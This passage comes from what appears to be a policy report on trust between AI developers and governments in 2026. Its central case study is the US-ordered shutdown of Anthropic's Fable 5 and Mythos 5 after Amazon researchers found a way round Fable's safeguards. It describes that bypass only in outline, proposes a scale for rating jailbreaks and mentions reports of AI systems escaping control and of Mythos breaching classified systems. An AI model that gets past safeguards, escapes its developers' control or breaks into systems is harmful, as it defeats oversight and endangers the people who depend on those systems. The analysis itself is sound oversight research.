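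Besides the testing scheme, Trump's order directs agencies to strengthen federal systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also lists a new clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The clearinghouse could help in an emergency by giving companies a more obvious place to send urgent warnings.

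The order is better for crisis readiness than no arrangement. Testers who have spent a month with a model would have some idea of how it behaves, and a company can plan a release around a fixed window. But the classified thresholds make planning harder, because a company can't tell from the public text whether its next model is covered. Neither can a hospital, cloud provider or foreign government that might have to respond if the model escaped.

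### The unpublished framework

By mid-October the White House had still not published the detailed rules for this testing. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in the title of his article in the journal Lawfare. He also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This uncertainty mattered in practice that autumn, when Britain's access to American models depended on what the US government would allow.

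Conner's description may be fair even though the order rules out licensing, because a company is less free to refuse a government request when refusing has serious consequences. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon in February and lost its federal business within hours. In the same month that Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. A company that knew this would probably hand over a model when asked and be careful about disputing the results. Officials could not conclude from such cooperation that the company trusted them.

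The government has sensible reasons to keep some of the framework secret. If developers knew the exact thresholds, they could adjust a model to score just below them. Foreign intelligence services would also like to know which abilities worry American officials most, and how well the government can test for them. These reasons apply much more to the tests and their results than to the procedure. Without helping anyone build a weapon, the government could publish who receives a model, who can see the findings, how a company can dispute them and what happens on the thirty-first day.

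Withholding the framework is weak evidence of bad faith, since the government had made no known promise to publish it and security is a plausible motive. But while the framework remains secret, only the government and perhaps the company will know if the government breaks its own rules for testing.

A second voluntary arrangement is just as hard to check. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

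### CAISI in late 2026

Developers would most naturally deal with CAISI, the American testing institute. In April 2026 the government hired a director for it and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of its parent agency, NIST, has been acting director alongside his own job. Other staff have also left, and in November the institute was still not publishing its reports.

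Turnover does more damage to an institute that companies work with voluntarily than to a regulator. CAISI depends on staff whom the companies' engineers know and respect, and when one leaves, someone has to rebuild those relationships. OpenAI evidently saw a problem, because by August it had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

The White House has also been taking closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, around the time CAISI lost its first director of the year, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage it. A White House official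 cited coordination problems as a reason for the move.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two accounts broadly agree, but both rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many staff now take instructions from the White House or on what subjects.

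Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. A developer could have the opposite worry, because the people who receive its test results may also be deciding which partners and customers it can serve. In September, for example, Cairncross's office asked American companies to let the government test new models before Britain did. A company in a dispute with the White House might hesitate to show its model's worst failures to an institute that reports there.

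Defenders of the change reply that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, especially about emergencies, because a tester with a direct line to the White House could warn officials much faster than OpenAI's email reached Australian ministers. But this requires only a reliable way to pass on warnings, not White House supervision of the tests.

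The change is weak evidence of political interference, because nobody has shown that an official altered a finding. It is better evidence of limited capacity, since a small institute with an acting director and an unsettled chain of command would struggle to advise on several companies' models at once. Both worries would ease if the institute resumed publishing reports, including some that embarrassed a company the White House favored.

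### How secrecy and reversals affect shared understanding

A developer's security team that couldn't reach officials overnight would have to infer what they wanted, as a subordinate does under mission command. The team would look to the rules and to officials' past behavior, but even if it wanted to do what the government would want, it might not know what that was. The rules for testing are secret, and the government has been inconsistent. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and then called the company a security risk. It considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude in the same week that it banned Claude. It also apparently reversed itself within weeks on sharing models with Britain.

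Officials can answer that the technology changed too fast for any fixed policy to keep up. When the Pentagon signed its contract in July 2025, no developer had a model like Mythos. A government that kept a hands-off policy after seeing what Mythos could do to computer networks would have deserved more criticism than one that changed course. Companies have also repeatedly rewritten their own safety policies, so they can hardly expect officials to be more consistent than they are.

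This defense works well for the June order and reasonably well for the decision to test models at home first. It does not work for the events of February, because Claude did not become more dangerous between the Tuesday Hegseth praised it and the Friday he banned Anthropic. Companies usually see changes in what models can do before anyone else, so they can prepare for a policy that follows those changes, but not for one that depends on the state of a negotiation.

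Secrecy also does less harm when the people who would respond to an emergency know the secrets. If officials have briefed the security teams at every large developer, the unpublished framework may do little harm there. Nobody outside can confirm that they have, and the briefings would also have to reach cloud providers, operators of critical services and allied institutes to be much use in a crisis that spread.

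Australia has been more open about its own mistakes. The correspondence it released on the Medicare breach embarrassed the government, but companies that need to warn it of a future breach can now read what went wrong and ask for a contact who can be reached at any hour.

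## A worked case: the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, American officials decided within about a day that a model already in public use was too dangerous to leave online. Its developer, Anthropic, had to decide whether to rely on their assessment and switch it off. This is the closest any event so far has come to a real test of how a developer and a government make emergency decisions, though it was not a loss of control, since no agent had escaped and there was no known victim.

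### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released the model in two forms on Tuesday, June 9, as it later did with the 5.1 versions. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to organizations in a program called Project Glasswing, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

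Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

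On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the weakness or take the model down. Dario Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. According to a Politico report cited by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

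Senior engineers from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the administration let around 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### What officials had told Anthropic beforehand

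It is unclear whether the government had agreed to the launch. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy Fable, according to Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026). Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear the release would be the first test case for President Trump's new executive order on voluntary testing (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since one office may have approved the launch while another objected. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

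Officials were already unhappy about who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given them a list of 111 organizations to receive access, and they approved it. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* reports that the company then disclosed about 50 more that already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration first threatened export controls over this, a couple of weeks before imposing them. A person close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off the South Korean company when officials asked, without being threatened.

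Few people seem to have reviewed the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. It is unclear whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter.

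### The dispute over the facts

Most of what the public knows about Friday's calls comes from unnamed people with a side to defend.

| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model | It revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find | Later tests favor Anthropic |
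| Did the company refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything | It did not withdraw Fable until the order came; a refusal to fix it is unproven |
| How much warning did it get? | Officials spent hours asking for its help | It had 90 minutes, and the first call included no details | Both are possible, since the calls went on for much of the day |
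| Had a China-linked group got access to Mythos? | They suspected so | Officials never raised it in these talks | No public evidence |

On the first question, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company retested Amazon's examples, several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and neither seems to have publicly contradicted the results. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's paper, wrote that "It's not a jailbreak" and that defenders need the abilities the paper described (Ma, *'It's not a jailbreak'*, 2026).

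Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, was a little too reassuring. It mentioned only that known, minor flaws had been found, and Anthropic added the exploit code to its account on June 30. Weaker models could write that code too, but an official who had heard about it from Amazon might have thought Anthropic was playing down the finding. Officials also told Fox Business that five other companies had found a workaround, but there is no public account of what those companies saw.

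CAISI tested Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI has apparently published no account, so this verdict comes from the company it favors, although Lutnick's decision to lift the order is consistent with the verdict. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, the danger on June 12 was probably much smaller than officials feared. Even strong safeguards can have a serious flaw, but the retests suggest that Amazon had not found one.

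Officials gave several reasons for the order, not all of which call for the same remedy. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The suspicion about a China-linked group comes from one person who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A better safeguard on Fable would do nothing about a Chinese group that already had Mythos. The bypass was probably the main worry, since a better safeguard was a large part of the settlement.

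### Warning, evidence, decision, compliance and repair

Officials heard of Amazon's finding within two days of the launch, whereas OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. But they heard it from Amazon rather than Anthropic, and partly by luck. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make it less accidental. Anthropic thought the finding minor and is not known to have reported it to officials. The message also went from a chief executive to a treasury secretary, although Amazon's researchers and CAISI's testers were better able to judge it.

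The two sides shared evidence badly. Anthropic said the letter included no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. The company had to work out which report they meant. It probably identified the right one, so on Friday afternoon both sides may have been arguing about the same document without having gone through it together. An hour-long call between Amazon's researchers, Anthropic's engineers and CAISI might have narrowed the disagreement before anyone sent a letter.

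Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic publicly defended itself by saying that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get round, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Almost every real bypass, including Amazon's, falls between these two standards.

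The order was also far broader than the concern. It covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's finding was about Fable's safeguards and Mythos users already had a model with fewer safeguards. It covered every foreigner, whatever they used the model for, but an American criminal could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. The shutdown also hurt defenders. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA's red teams lost Mythos because their access came through Glasswing. The European Union lost access too, only days after being offered it following weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House.

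Anthropic switched off its two best models in under five hours on a Friday evening, while publicly maintaining that the government was wrong. But officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and it did not. It complied after it received a letter threatening criminal and civil penalties. Under the grading rule this is weak evidence of integrity, since fear of the penalties is enough to explain it. An official could conclude that Anthropic will promptly carry out a lawful order even when it disagrees, but not that it will act on a request before it has seen the reasons. The speed of the shutdown also disrupted customers' work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 27 that automated work had frozen mid-task, which could itself be dangerous in a hospital or a power company.

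The repair took longest, but joint testing did settle the matter. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also block more harmless coding requests. It made four commitments:

- Before releasing models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the models and their safeguards.
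- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. If Anthropic keeps its commitments, it will therefore be hard to tell whether it acted in good faith or out of fear that the requirement would return.

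Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's finding would presumably score very low on added ability. The scale would help in a future dispute only if officials adopted it too, which the June settlement did not commit them to do.

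### Whether distrust caused the failures

There was plenty of distrust, and it showed in what people on both sides told reporters. One administration official told Axios that colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now felt "They screwed us." Another complained to Fox Business that on Friday the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A person close to Anthropic replied that there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

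If distrust was the cause, officials should have been gentler with a company they trusted more. Something like this happened two weeks later, on June 26, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and no order followed. However, OpenAI had not yet launched the model publicly, so it had much less to undo, and it had just seen what happened when Anthropic argued. The administration also said it singled out Anthropic because no other model then on the market exceeded the level of Mythos, and presidential adviser David Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. The comparison therefore supports the distrust explanation only moderately.

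A gap in the law explains the breadth of the order better. Officials had no statute for withdrawing a dangerous model, so they used one designed to keep technology from foreigners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off letters of this kind. The legal basis for this letter was itself doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein nonetheless called the order "facially plausible", according to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI,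 told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", and at least one customer sued.

Lutnick could still have written a narrower order. One of the rules he relied on covers military intelligence users in particular countries, and it had never been used for anything like a worldwide ban. But Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products from within China, so an order limited to such countries would probably have left Fable online, and officials wanted it offline. They may have chosen a ban on all foreigners because the company could obey it only by shutting down, or they may never have asked whether the company could check users' nationality. Either way, officials had no direct power to order a shutdown, which made an overbroad order more likely, even between parties on good terms.

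Haste best explains why the letter lacked evidence. Officials imposed a worldwide license requirement about a day after Jassy's call, without a formal interagency review. But haste doesn't explain why the models stayed offline for 18 days. Anthropic said on the first night that other public models could do the same things, and CAISI could have checked that claim over the weekend. Some of the delay was practical, because the company needed time to build a new filter and several agencies had to agree. On June 27, the Pentagon and the NSA still had not approved Fable's return. Distrust may explain some of the rest, since officials would probably have accepted Anthropic's retests sooner if they had believed the company.

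The explanation most favorable to the government is that it faced a real danger and was right to act first, because a model can be restored after a weekend but an attack can't be undone. Anthropic had warned since April that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus said in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that "eventually a government takes you at your word". On June 11, the day Jassy called Bessent, a report emerged that the head of the NSA had told a senator that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *The Once and Future Fable 4* attributes that version to a series of misunderstandings about a test, but accepts that the model gave the testers a lot of help. Officials who had heard the more alarming version, and then learned that people could get past Fable's safeguards,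 had good reason to be frightened.

This justifies the request to take Fable down on Friday. It also suggests that Amodei should have agreed to a short pause while CAISI checked, though he had reason to worry that a pause with no agreed end would last until officials felt comfortable. The danger does not justify taking Mythos away from defenders or leaving the evidence out of the letter. It also fits poorly with leaving several other models online that could do what alarmed officials about Fable, especially after Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the whole industry's models.

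Distrust was therefore probably a contributing cause. It best explains why a request became an order within hours, and it made the shutdown longer than necessary. If the two sides had trusted each other completely, Amodei would probably have taken Fable down for the weekend, and officials would have sent him Amazon's report. But on Monday they could still have disagreed about whether the bypass was serious enough to keep the model offline, because neither side had defined "serious enough" in advance. An agreed threshold would have helped with that, even if the two sides disliked each other.

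## Testing whether the record predicts conduct in a crisis

A trust record is useful only if companies and governments behave in an emergency much as they did before it, and nobody has shown that they do. Showing this would require testing the record's predictive validity, the degree to which a measure taken beforehand matches what later happens. A university can test its entrance exam this way by comparing students' scores with their later grades. An official testing a trust record would need many developers, with both good and bad records, that had been through emergencies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and none has yet had an emergency of the kind officials fear most.

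A company's past conduct is a better guide to how it would act in an emergency when it closely resembles the conduct officials would need. Reporting a small breach is therefore better evidence than signing a statement of principles, which resembles nothing a company would do in an emergency. Past conduct is also a better guide if the same people are still in charge and face similar incentives. The record should include things the company would rather have hidden, because otherwise it will mostly measure the company's publicity.

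Other fields have had their emergencies, and investigators have gone through the files afterwards.

### Pandemic scores and public trust

Before COVID-19, experts scored most countries on their readiness for a pandemic. The best-known measures were the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary process run by the World Health Organization, and the Global Health Security Index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in the Lancet by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, tested these scores against what happened during the pandemic.

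The researchers estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted the infection rates for conditions such as season, altitude and income, and they adjusted the death rates among infected people for age and health. They then compared the adjusted rates with 12 preparedness indices, seven measures of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions.

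The preparedness indices had no meaningful association with infections or the death rate among infected people. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic ranked low on the main indices but kept their adjusted infection rates low. Bollyky and colleagues suspect that the indices miss the effects of poor leadership and dysfunctional politics.

Trust was a better predictor of infections. The estimates imply that there would have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%) if every country had had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40.3% fewer (24.3% to 51.4%) if people everywhere had trusted each other as much as Danes do. Neither kind of trust was associated with the death rate among infected people.

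These figures are valid only if trust caused the difference, which a comparison of whole countries can't establish. Low trust between people tends to go with inequality and corruption, which may explain some of the effect attributed to trust. In partial defense of the indices, their designers meant them to find gaps, not to predict outcomes. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) also found that better-prepared countries had more complete data on infections and deaths. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for underreporting, but if they corrected too little, well-prepared countries would look worse than they were.

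The finding by Ledesma and colleagues also suggests when a readiness score might work. Countries' preparedness, which includes the ability to detect and count cases, predicted how completely they counted them. It did not predict how the pandemic went, which depended on many other things. Similarly, a developer's reporting record might predict how fast it would report an emergency, but not how the emergency would end.

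The 40% figure concerns public trust, so it isn't evidence that governments and AI companies need to trust each other. The surveys asked people whether most people can be trusted and how much confidence they had in their government. That kind of trust matters in a pandemic because millions of people decide separately whether to stay at home or get vaccinated, and no government can watch them all. An AI developer is a single organization, and a few of its employees can switch off a model. Officials can inspect the developer, question its engineers and perhaps take it to court. They can also trust it too much and stop checking, and the pandemic figures don't measure that danger.

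Rival developers may be the closest parallel, since they find it easier to halt together than alone, much as people follow health rules more willingly if they expect their neighbors to follow them too. This is only an analogy, and it can't be tested with the pandemic data.

### Distrust at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could no longer cool the reactors properly, and three of their cores were damaged. The fullest official account is *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), for which a parliamentary commission interviewed 1,167 people.

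TEPCO urgently needed to vent the first reactor to relieve pressure. As procedure required, it told the nuclear regulator, NISA, that it was working on this. The commission could not confirm that NISA passed the decision on to the prime minister's office. The office heard little, saw no venting and lost faith in the company. At the plant, workers were trying to vent the reactor by flashlight, using a manual with missing sections. Prime Minister Naoto Kan then went there to direct them himself, which took up the managers' time and confused the chain of command.

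The commission thought TEPCO's head office might have prevented the distrust by explaining early how bad the situation was. Neither the company's chairman nor its president was present or reachable when the accident began. TEPCO complained that the prime minister's office had ignored the agreed communication route and given instructions "seriously out of touch" with conditions at the plant, according to Eco-Business' *TEPCO compiled final report on Fukushima nuclear accident*. Both complaints may be fair. The emergency center meant to connect the two sides had lost power in the earthquake.

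Head office failed to report some things because it didn't know about them. According to the International House of Japan (2026), operators in the control room were inclined to think a cooling system on the first reactor had stopped, but that view never reached the emergency headquarters.

The following evening, workers began pumping seawater into the first reactor. The prime minister's office was worried that seawater might restart the nuclear reaction. In its interim report, TEPCO said its headquarters decided to suspend the pumping because it felt it could not continue without the prime minister's approval. The plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, thought this was a mistake, and the pumping continued. According to The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011), he told his workers to disregard the order to stop before he gave it.

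TEPCO later told the public that the pumping had stopped for 55 minutes. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *TEPCO continued seawater injection at reactor without interruption* reports that the pumping had never stopped, and that this emerged only when the company questioned Yoshida.

Many people admire what Yoshida did. Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster*, drawing on an independent inquiry, credits the seawater with eventually containing the accident. But an official who had studied TEPCO's record could hardly have predicted his decision, because he made it himself, against the company's orders. Headquarters did what it thought the prime minister wanted, as a trustworthy company might, and the result could have been worse if Yoshida had obeyed. His deception was also dangerous, because it left the government with a false picture of the reactor.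 If he had been wrong, nobody above him would have known to correct the mistake.

Basic facts of the crisis are still in dispute. The inquiry described in Scientific American said TEPCO's president had demanded the plant's evacuation, but the parliamentary commission found no trace of a decision to withdraw completely. If investigators can't agree on how a company behaved in an emergency, it is hard to say whether its earlier record predicted that behavior.

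TEPCO's habits, however, do seem to have carried over into the crisis. The company and NISA had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power to the plant. TEPCO had quietly moved its own deadline for earthquake safety checks from June 2009 to January 2016, and had added none of the required reinforcements to the three oldest reactors. It had lobbied through its industry federation against rules on severe accidents. When a severe accident happened, TEPCO's emergency manual was useless. The commission's chairman wrote that the industry had come to accept covering up small accidents. After the disaster, TEPCO withheld information it considered uncertain or inconvenient.

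Much of this was hidden at the time. NISA kept no records of its tsunami warnings to TEPCO, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence that the two had colluded. Someone assessing TEPCO from public documents in 2010 would have missed the most alarming parts.

Warning signs are also easier to find once you know which plant failed. Tohoku Electric belonged to the same lobbying federation, but its Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and shut down safely. A prediction based on lobbying alone would have been wrong about Onagawa.

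### BP and the size of the leak

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well beneath it leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for about 84 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*. The federal government directed the response, but BP, which owned the well, and its contractors had the ships, underwater robots and engineers, so the company that had caused the spill did most of the work of stopping it. *Stopping the Spill*, a staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, calls the effort to control the well "unprecedented." An AI emergency would probably also start with the government relying on the company that caused it.

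The worst dispute was over how much oil was escaping. Officials first estimated 5,000 barrels a day. A federal team later calculated at least 11,000, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil*. The final estimate was more than 200 million gallons in total, or over 55,000 barrels a day, about eleven times the first estimate.

A wrong number could have caused practical harm, because a device that can capture 5,000 barrels a day is of little use against a leak of 55,000. The commission's staff thought the bad figures might have hindered efforts to contain the leak, according to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), which quotes the commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*.

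The government was partly to blame for the low public estimates of the Deepwater Horizon spill. PBS's *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size* (2010) reports that the White House budget office refused to let federal scientists publish their worst-case estimates. Staff of the presidential commission on the spill wrote that the low figures made the government look either "not fully competent to handle the spill or not fully candid". The first is a failure of ability and the second a failure of integrity, and the public couldn't tell which it was seeing. BP was also to blame, and in 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to obstructing a congressional inquiry into how much oil was leaking.

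BP had a poor safety record before the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers five years earlier. Someone who knew this might have predicted another accident, but BP's response would have been harder to predict. The company worked hard to close the well, but it misled Congress about how much oil was leaking. A single grade for trustworthiness would have been wrong about one or the other. An official would have needed to predict separately whether BP would try to stop the leak and whether it would report the size of the leak honestly.

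### Too much trust in Boeing

Japan's prime minister trusted TEPCO too little during the accident, but the regulator had trusted it too much for years beforehand. The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer case of excessive trust. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, formally delegates some of the certification work to manufacturers' own employees. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

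The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about MCAS and had concealed crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The Boeing employees who did the FAA's work had conflicts of interest. At Boeing's urging, FAA managers sometimes rejected safety concerns raised by the agency's own technical experts. The committee concluded that there had been "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

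Someone measuring trust before the crashes would probably have scored this relationship highly, because Boeing and the FAA's managers had worked together for decades, shared a technical vocabulary and rarely fought in public. But the managers' confidence in Boeing made them less likely to listen to the experts who could have found the problem. The aircraft kept flying for more than four months after the first crash.

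The best defense of the arrangement is that it usually works. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that a panel of outside safety experts credited the certification process with helping to make American aviation the safest in the world. The panel wanted changes but opposed dismantling delegation. It may well be right about the system as a whole, and the House report was written by the Democratic majority's staff, but neither point explains away the hidden information. However good the delegation rules were, the FAA could not have checked Boeing's work on MCAS properly without that information.

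A quiet, friendly relationship between an AI developer and a testing institute is poor evidence of readiness. An assessor would learn more by asking when the institute last told the company something it didn't want to hear, and what the company did about it.

### Chemical companies that signed a safety code

These disasters are individual cases, and investigators chose them because something had gone badly wrong. Research on voluntary codes is better because it compares hundreds of companies that signed with hundreds that did not. The best-studied code is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and ruined the industry's reputation.

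The code resembled the promises that AI companies have made to governments. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no specific targets for reducing pollution. Members graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the code's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file by law, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products.

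Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the code had made things worse, but more confident that it had not helped. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the code.

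Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticized this research for using unreliable production figures (a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80) and, in the second comparison, for relying on the few plants whose membership changed. They extended the data to 2001 and used a different method, designed to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They also found that members did not reduce their pollution relative to similar plants. In several of their estimates, members' toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, rose by 7% to 9% compared with the others.

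Accidents are closer to an emergency than routine pollution is, and the evidence on them is more favorable to the code. Some estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, although the size of the effect varies several-fold with the method. It is less clear that outside certification, which the program made mandatory in 2005, added anything. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at members' plants. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

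King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the safety institute that American nuclear operators set up for themselves. Other research credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents, and it was backed by a powerful government regulator. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programs use clear and impartial evaluation, and outside pressure to discipline members.

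An official should therefore give a developer almost no credit for signing a voluntary commitment. But this research did not test whether a company that kept a precise and expensive promise would keep the next one.

### Reasons to doubt any prediction

An emergency can change a developer's incentives so much that its earlier conduct hardly helps predict whether it will try to stop the harm. Earlier conduct may still help predict whether the developer will be honest about the harm, because the incentive to hide facts can remain. A company that fights every regulation still doesn't want its agent to shut down hospitals. BP had every reason to close its well, since it was losing oil, money and its reputation every day. But federal fines for a spill depend partly on how many barrels escape, so BP also had a reason to prefer a low estimate while it was trying to stop the leak. A developer might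 likewise work all night to contain an agent and still be slow to admit how long the agent had been loose.

Strangers can also come to trust each other quickly. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, studied how people such as film crews do difficult work together without a shared history. They found that members assume from the start that the others will do what people in their roles normally do. Each member also has a professional reputation to protect. An engineer from Anthropic and a tester from CAISI might therefore work well together within an hour, even if their bosses don't trust each other.

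But swift trust depends on clear roles. At Fukushima, the parliamentary commission found that the boundaries between the parties' responsibilities were unclear. The government and TEPCO did not form a joint team until March 15, four days after the earthquake, and the team had no legal authority. Officials who hope to rely on swift trust therefore have to settle beforehand who does what.

Officials can also manage without trust if the law lets them compel a company to act, because the company's past goodwill then matters less. Anthropic, for example, switched off its models within hours of a government order in June 2026. But compulsion works best for a simple act that officials can verify. Yoshida's workers kept pumping after a direct order to stop, and his superiors didn't find out. Compulsion is also much less useful for getting engineers to volunteer what they suspect but can't yet prove.

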